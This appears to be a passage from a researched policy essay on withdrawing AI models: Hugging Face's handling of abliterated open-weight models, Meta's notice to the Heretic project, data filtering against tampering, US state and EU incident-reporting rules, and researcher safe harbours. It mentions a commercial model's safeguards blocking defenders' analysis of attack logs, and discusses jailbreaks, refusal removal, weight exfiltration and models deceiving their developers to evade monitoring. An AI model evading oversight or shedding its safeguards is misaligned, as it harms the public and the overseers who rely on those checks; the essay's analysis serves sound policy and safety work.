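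Besides deleting a model, Hugging Face can ask the uploader for changes, rank the model lower, restrict interactions with it or suspend the account. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face has also reserved the right to act on content outside the listed categories. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page says that reporting a model opens a public discussion. That discussion could prompt people to download the model before it is removed.

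Audnai's remaining GLM-5.3 is "gated", so users must accept conditions before they can download the files. This offers limited protection because the uploader controls access. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, approval is automatic by default, so anyone who shares their details with the uploader gets access at once. An uploader can approve each request by hand instead, but someone who publishes an unrestricted model has little reason to be selective. Gating also can't control what people do with the files after downloading them, as Meta found with LLaMA.

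Models can also come back after a website removes them. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, changed its rules and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then put thousands of them on Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not answer questions about those models either. Still, 5,000 is at most a tenth of what Civitai deleted, so the removal may have made many of the models harder to find.

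### Meta's notice to Heretic

The website acted in Audnai's case, apparently without the original developer's involvement. Meta acted more directly in May 2026, when a company representing it sent the Heretic project a legal notice about edited versions of Meta's Llama models.

The project complied. In a partly sarcastic statement signed by its "Chief Heretic", it said it was "recanting" its Llama derivatives and had removed them from every model repository it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. It also criticised how Meta had developed Llama, and promised that AI would stay "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity".

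The deletion removed only what the project had published, not copies that other people had downloaded or Llama models that others had edited with the same program. Nobody appears to have counted how many of these remain. The project also kept the program, which matters more than the deleted files because anyone with the original Llama weights can use it to make a new version.

Meta's notice seems to have made the Heretic project harder to shut down. The project copied its code to Codeberg, a code-sharing site hosted in Germany, and planned more copies elsewhere. It also said it was developing ways to keep its models available without relying on any one provider. Weidmann had similar plans in case Hugging Face began to remove abliterated models. Meta got the files taken down, but it may have to deal with several hosts in different countries if it sends another notice.

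### Whether Hugging Face should remove them

Critics of the present arrangement mostly accept that Hugging Face cannot stop a determined criminal. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such people could remove the safeguards themselves, but he objects to making the modified models available to everyone. He calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic".

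There is some evidence that extremists and criminals are interested in these models. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic. These are anecdotes, and the first rests only on the person's own claim. The evidence of misuse is much stronger for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

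Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at a research centre in Nebraska, worries more about abliterated models encouraging people than about the information they provide. He describes these models responding cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb, which could push an isolated person further. This is a good reason to care about small models as well as strong ones, because a model doesn't need expert knowledge to encourage someone.

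Weidmann sees an abliterated model as a tool that answers questions, much like a search engine, and says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He offers no figures, which would be hard to collect because the models run on people's own computers. He also objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and fears that only the powerful will have access to unrestricted models. That fear has some basis, since companies already give unrestricted versions to approved partners.

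Some of the legitimate uses are well established. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests models for AI developers, cites cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Hunter says police could use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. Even Woodward agrees that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff gave the attack logs to a leading commercial model, whose safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own servers. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, urges other security teams to prepare one in advance. The incident supports the case for open-weight models more than the case for abliterated ones, since neither account describes the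 replacement as abliterated.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, according to the Taiwanese news story *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

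The effect of a removal also depends on the model's size. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, and anyone who can afford to rent it can probably afford the $1,200 for abliteration, though they may lack the skill. Deleting a ready-made copy therefore stops fewer dangerous users than the download figures suggest. Small models run on cheap laptops, so deleting them would inconvenience a much larger number of casual users, most of whom could do little damage with them. The case for removal is strongest when a model is powerful and its uploader openly markets it as a weapon. Taking it down would hinder researchers very little, and Hugging Face's policy already allows it.

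### Safeguards that survive editing

Trained refusals mostly do not survive editing, which makes developers more reliant on Hugging Face's help. Some researchers are therefore trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering the training data, for instance by removing texts that would help someone make a biological weapon. Abliteration cannot supply knowledge that a model never learned, even if it stops the model from refusing.

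Filtering had produced mixed results by March 2026, when Casper and colleagues published their review. In several experiments it greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but another team found it ineffective with OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does not produce lasting safeguards when it targets a narrow scientific topic or a general tendency such as toxicity.

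A project led by Kyle O'Brien, who co-wrote the review, developed a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. However, it also removed many harmless documents, which could leave a model without useful knowledge.

It is much less clear that filtering could work for hacking. A programmer who repairs a security flaw needs to understand it about as well as the person who exploits it, so removing that knowledge could make the model worse at defence and perhaps at programming in general. Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws.

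Someone with enough suitable data can also teach a filtered model what it is missing. Casper and colleagues therefore think that protection against tampering can at best make harmful changes too burdensome to be worthwhile. That goal is useful if each attacker has to pay separately. If a better safeguard raised the cost of unlocking a model like GLM-5.3 from $1,200 to $100,000, most criminals would give up, but if one group paid and posted the result on Hugging Face, everyone else could download it for free. Such a safeguard would work much better if websites also removed unlocked copies quickly.

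Casper and colleagues also recommend that developers test how a model behaves after tampering, and release it in stages before publishing the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. During the two weeks in August when only its partners had access, Z.ai could still have changed the model or decided not to publish it.

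## Reporting duties and the reasons to act fast or hold back

A developer that keeps its weights private, unlike Z.ai, can still withdraw a model after release, but the law rarely requires it to. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain incidents, but none requires them to withdraw a model. The European Union's rules come closer to requiring withdrawal, but they leave most of the judgment to the company.

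### Three state laws that wait for an injury

The state laws cover "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They share a definition of the "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
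- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

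A developer whose weights are stolen therefore doesn't have to report the theft until somebody gets hurt. Bypassing a safeguard isn't on the list, so a jailbreak has to be reported only if it leads to one of the listed harms. If a jailbroken chatbot helped one person poison another, the developer would probably not have to report it, because nobody touched the weights and a single death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Neither the Discord group's use of Claude Mythos Preview nor the Fable 5 jailbreak seems to have met the definition.

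The rule for emergencies has the same gap. All three laws require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after an injury. Read literally, these laws don't require a developer to report that thieves are about to use its model in their first attack, though it would be reckless to stay silent.

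The definition is stricter than Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks in one respect. It excludes dangerous information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not an AI model. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5, that rival models could produce the same answers, would therefore be weak under this definition.

In less urgent cases, California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to tell its Office of Emergency Services. New York will allow 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the amended form introduced in January 2026, developers will report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the amendment in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

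Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour limit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, and reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. This duty starts on 1 January 2027 too, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. In both states, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

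The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that face them. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The reporting duty applies whatever the developer's revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out, but the January text imposes the fines only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For the smallest of those, $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue.

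### How a company's own promises can bind it

A state could still penalise a company for failing to withdraw a model if the company had promised to do so. California and New York require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. If the framework says the company will suspend a model after a certain kind of incident, leaving the model online after such an incident would break the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes substantially the same requirement in Illinois, starting in 2028. The drawback is that a careful lawyer will advise the company to promise as little as possible.

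Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could probably keep quiet about the theft of its weights if nobody had been hurt, but telling customers that the weights were secure would be risky.

Even when a company reports an incident, the public may not hear about it for a long time. All three states exempt the reports from their freedom-of-information laws. New York's office will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2028, and an agency in Illinois will do so from 2029.

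The laws also do little about modified open-weight models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, says the original developer does not count as the frontier developer of a version that an unrelated person has modified. Under that wording, the company that trained a model would not have to report anything about an abliterated copy, and the person who abliterated it is unlikely to report it voluntarily.

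### The European Union's deadlines

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) does. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission considers it an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

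The code gives a company two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

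The five-day category expressly includes the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", even if nobody is hurt. This is the biggest difference from the state laws. The deadline applies when the model's involvement "led to" the breach, so a company's lawyers might argue that it doesn't apply if a contractor copies the file, because the contractor caused the breach and the model was only what he took. I doubt that argument would succeed, since the brackets around "self" suggest that the code covers theft by people as well as by the model itself.

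A jailbreak that has done no harm doesn't trigger any of these reporting deadlines. But it may undermine the safety report that the company gave the EU's AI Office when it released the model. In that case, the company has to revise the report within a "reasonable amount of time" and share the new version within five business days of approving it.

The code also requires a company to take appropriate measures if it finds that a model's systemic risks are no longer acceptable. These measures include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary". The requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the company itself writes and applies the criteria for what is acceptable. But the Commission has also had enforcement powers, including model recalls, since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

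| Rules | Weights copied, nobody hurt | Safeguard bypassed, nobody hurt | Who receives incident reports | Must the company withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No report | No report | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No report | No report | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | No report | No report | Emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | No |
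| EU AI Act and code | Probably a report within five days | No incident report, but perhaps a revised safety report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, within 2 to 15 days | Only if the company or the Commission finds it necessary |

China's rules are more direct because they require action as well as a report. Companies that detect illegal content or misuse of a generative AI service must "promptly" stop generating the content, fix the problem and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). However, this requirement concerns what a service produces and would be of little use once somebody has copied the weights.

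### An invented theft

Suppose a large American developer sells a hosted model in all three states and in Europe, and has signed the EU code. At noon on Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that a contractor has copied the weights to a private drive. Nobody seems to have used the copy.

No reporting deadline starts in California, New York or Illinois. The EU's five-day deadline starts, at least on the cautious reading, so the company should send the AI Office an initial report by 6 March. That report can be incomplete, because the code doesn't require the cause of the incident until later.

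At noon on 20 March, the company learns that criminals bought the copy and used it to attack a hospital, and that a patient died as a result. It must now report to New York and Illinois by noon on 23 March, report the death to the AI Office by 30 March, and tell California by 4 April. If the criminals are threatening a second hospital, the company must warn a suitable authority by noon on 21 March. If the attack also did serious and irreversible damage to the hospital's operations, the company must report to the AI Office by 22 March instead of 30 March.

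The American states would therefore learn of the theft about three weeks after the company did, and only because someone had died. An earlier report might have helped the police find the contractor before he sold the copy. Taking the company's own service offline wouldn't have stopped the criminals, because they weren't using it.

### Why a company would act fast

Fines are a minor reason to act quickly, but lawsuits could cost far more. Victims can't sue under the RAISE Act, but it leaves companies' duties under other laws intact, so a victim could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. The company could blame the attacker, but that defence would be much less persuasive if its own records showed it had known about a stolen key for a week and left it active.

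Reputation matters as well. If a company finds, fixes and announces a problem itself, the news coverage is partly about its competence. Anthropic lost that chance in April 2026, when the public learned about the Discord group from Bloomberg.

A model is also an expensive asset, and an intruder with access can collect its answers to train a competitor. The intruder can collect more every hour, so cutting off access early limits the loss even if they have already taken a lot. This reasoning is weaker for leaked weights, as Meta found when it closed the LLaMA download link.

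Some harm happens too fast for a slow decision. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in less than an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They note that stock exchanges and nuclear plants have automatic shutdown systems for this reason. AI agents that act without supervision could cause losses as quickly.

Governments also put pressure on companies. Since the export-control order against Fable 5, every large developer has known that if it is reluctant to carry out a shutdown, officials may impose a much broader one. This is a good reason to answer a call from the White House quickly, but it may also push companies to withdraw models over minor problems.

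### Why a company would wait

The most defensible reason to delay withdrawing a model is that other people need it. Microsoft's Tay was online for only 16 hours and Meta's Galactica for three days, too short for many customers to come to depend on them. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to become less willing to pull a model as more customers adopt AI and use it for more sensitive work.

The time since a model's release is probably a poorer guide to how much customers depend on it than it was in 2023. Fable 5 had been public for about three days when Anthropic took it offline, about as long as Galactica, yet a customer went to court over the government's order. A business that already uses a company's API can switch to the newest model by changing the model name in its software, so it can quickly come to depend on that model.

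An older model can replace the withdrawn one for some users, but not all. O'Brien and colleagues note that a substitute that accepts shorter inputs would fail on any prompt above its limit. Even if a contract protects the developer from being sued over such failures, a hospital's patients could still be harmed if the hospital never prepared a backup.

False alarms are another reason to hesitate, and a little arithmetic shows when hesitation is justified. Suppose an outage costs a company $2 million an hour, while a real attack would do $50 million of damage an hour. Shutting down is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. Now suppose the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, because the rest falls on strangers. From its own point of view, the threshold is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. If the probability is 20%, the company saves money by staying online,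 although everyone else would be better off if it shut down. (The example ignores what an outage costs customers, which would justify somewhat more caution about shutting down.)

I think this is the strongest argument for making companies liable, since liability moves a company's threshold closer to the one that would be best for everyone. Better alarms would also help. O'Brien and colleagues suggest matching the response to the evidence, so that a weak signal justifies filtering some answers but a shutdown requires a strong one.

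Lost revenue is harder to fix because it depends on competitors. A company that withdraws a model may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and some of them won't come back. It may also doubt that withdrawing the model will achieve much if an open-weight model is likely to have the same abilities within months. O'Brien and colleagues mention a possible remedy from shipping, where owners pool large losses in a mutual insurance club. A similar club of AI companies could compensate a member that had to withdraw a model, provided its rules kept out companies that took risks at the others' expense.

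Finally, a company may want to watch an intruder before cutting him off. Watching a group like Storm-2139, for example, might have revealed the rest of its stolen keys. The company can reduce the danger by quietly lowering the intruder's request limit and filtering the model's answers to him. Reporting deadlines keep running while it watches, but a confidential report to a state agency shouldn't alert him.

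Outsiders, including customers, can't easily tell whether a company that waits is protecting patients, studying an intruder or protecting its sales. The company has a strong incentive to mention only the first two reasons.

### Researchers who look like attackers

None of these calculations includes the harm that quick bans can do to researchers. Someone who tests a model's safeguards in good faith sends much the same requests as someone who wants to misuse it. If the company bans the researcher before investigating, she may lose an account she needs for other work and may hesitate to report her next finding. OpenAI reinstated Pliny, but he is famous, and a graduate student would have less influence over an appeal.

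A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow certain rules. To be much use in AI, it would also have to protect them from account bans, because they can't study a hosted model without an account.

The EU code contains a version of both protections. Companies that sign it promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their tests or for publishing what they find. Closing an evaluator's account as punishment would presumably count as technical retaliation. The evaluators have to meet several conditions:

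- They must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission.
- They must not deliberately misuse confidential user data, and must delete any they come across as soon as the law allows.
- They must not deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety.
- They must not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

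The company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of a finding, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. Anthropic took less than three weeks to block the technique in the Amazon report.

The code also requires companies to give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies can skip this for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to an existing one, or safer. This access makes the tests far more informative, but every evaluator is another person who could share a login, as the contractor's employee did with Mythos Preview. The code lets companies apply stricter security and selection rules to the versions with the fewest safeguards, which seems necessary.

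The main weakness is that companies choose the evaluators. They have to publish their selection criteria, but someone who finds a jailbreak without applying first may have no protection. A broader safe harbour would cover anyone who met the conditions, even without the company's prior approval. Companies could reasonably object that attackers would then claim to be researchers when caught. Requiring prompt disclosure would deal with much of this problem, since few attackers report their methods to the company.

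A company's promise also binds only that company. A prosecutor could still bring charges, and a cloud provider could still close the researcher's account, so full protection would need legislation.

Companies vary in what they offer voluntarily. Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks is open to anyone, but when Barton-Cooper contacted xAI about a chemical-weapons jailbreak, the only response was an automatic reply.

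California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which gives researchers another route when a company ignores them. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A jailbreak like Barton-Cooper's wouldn't qualify as a critical safety incident unless someone had used it to cause harm.
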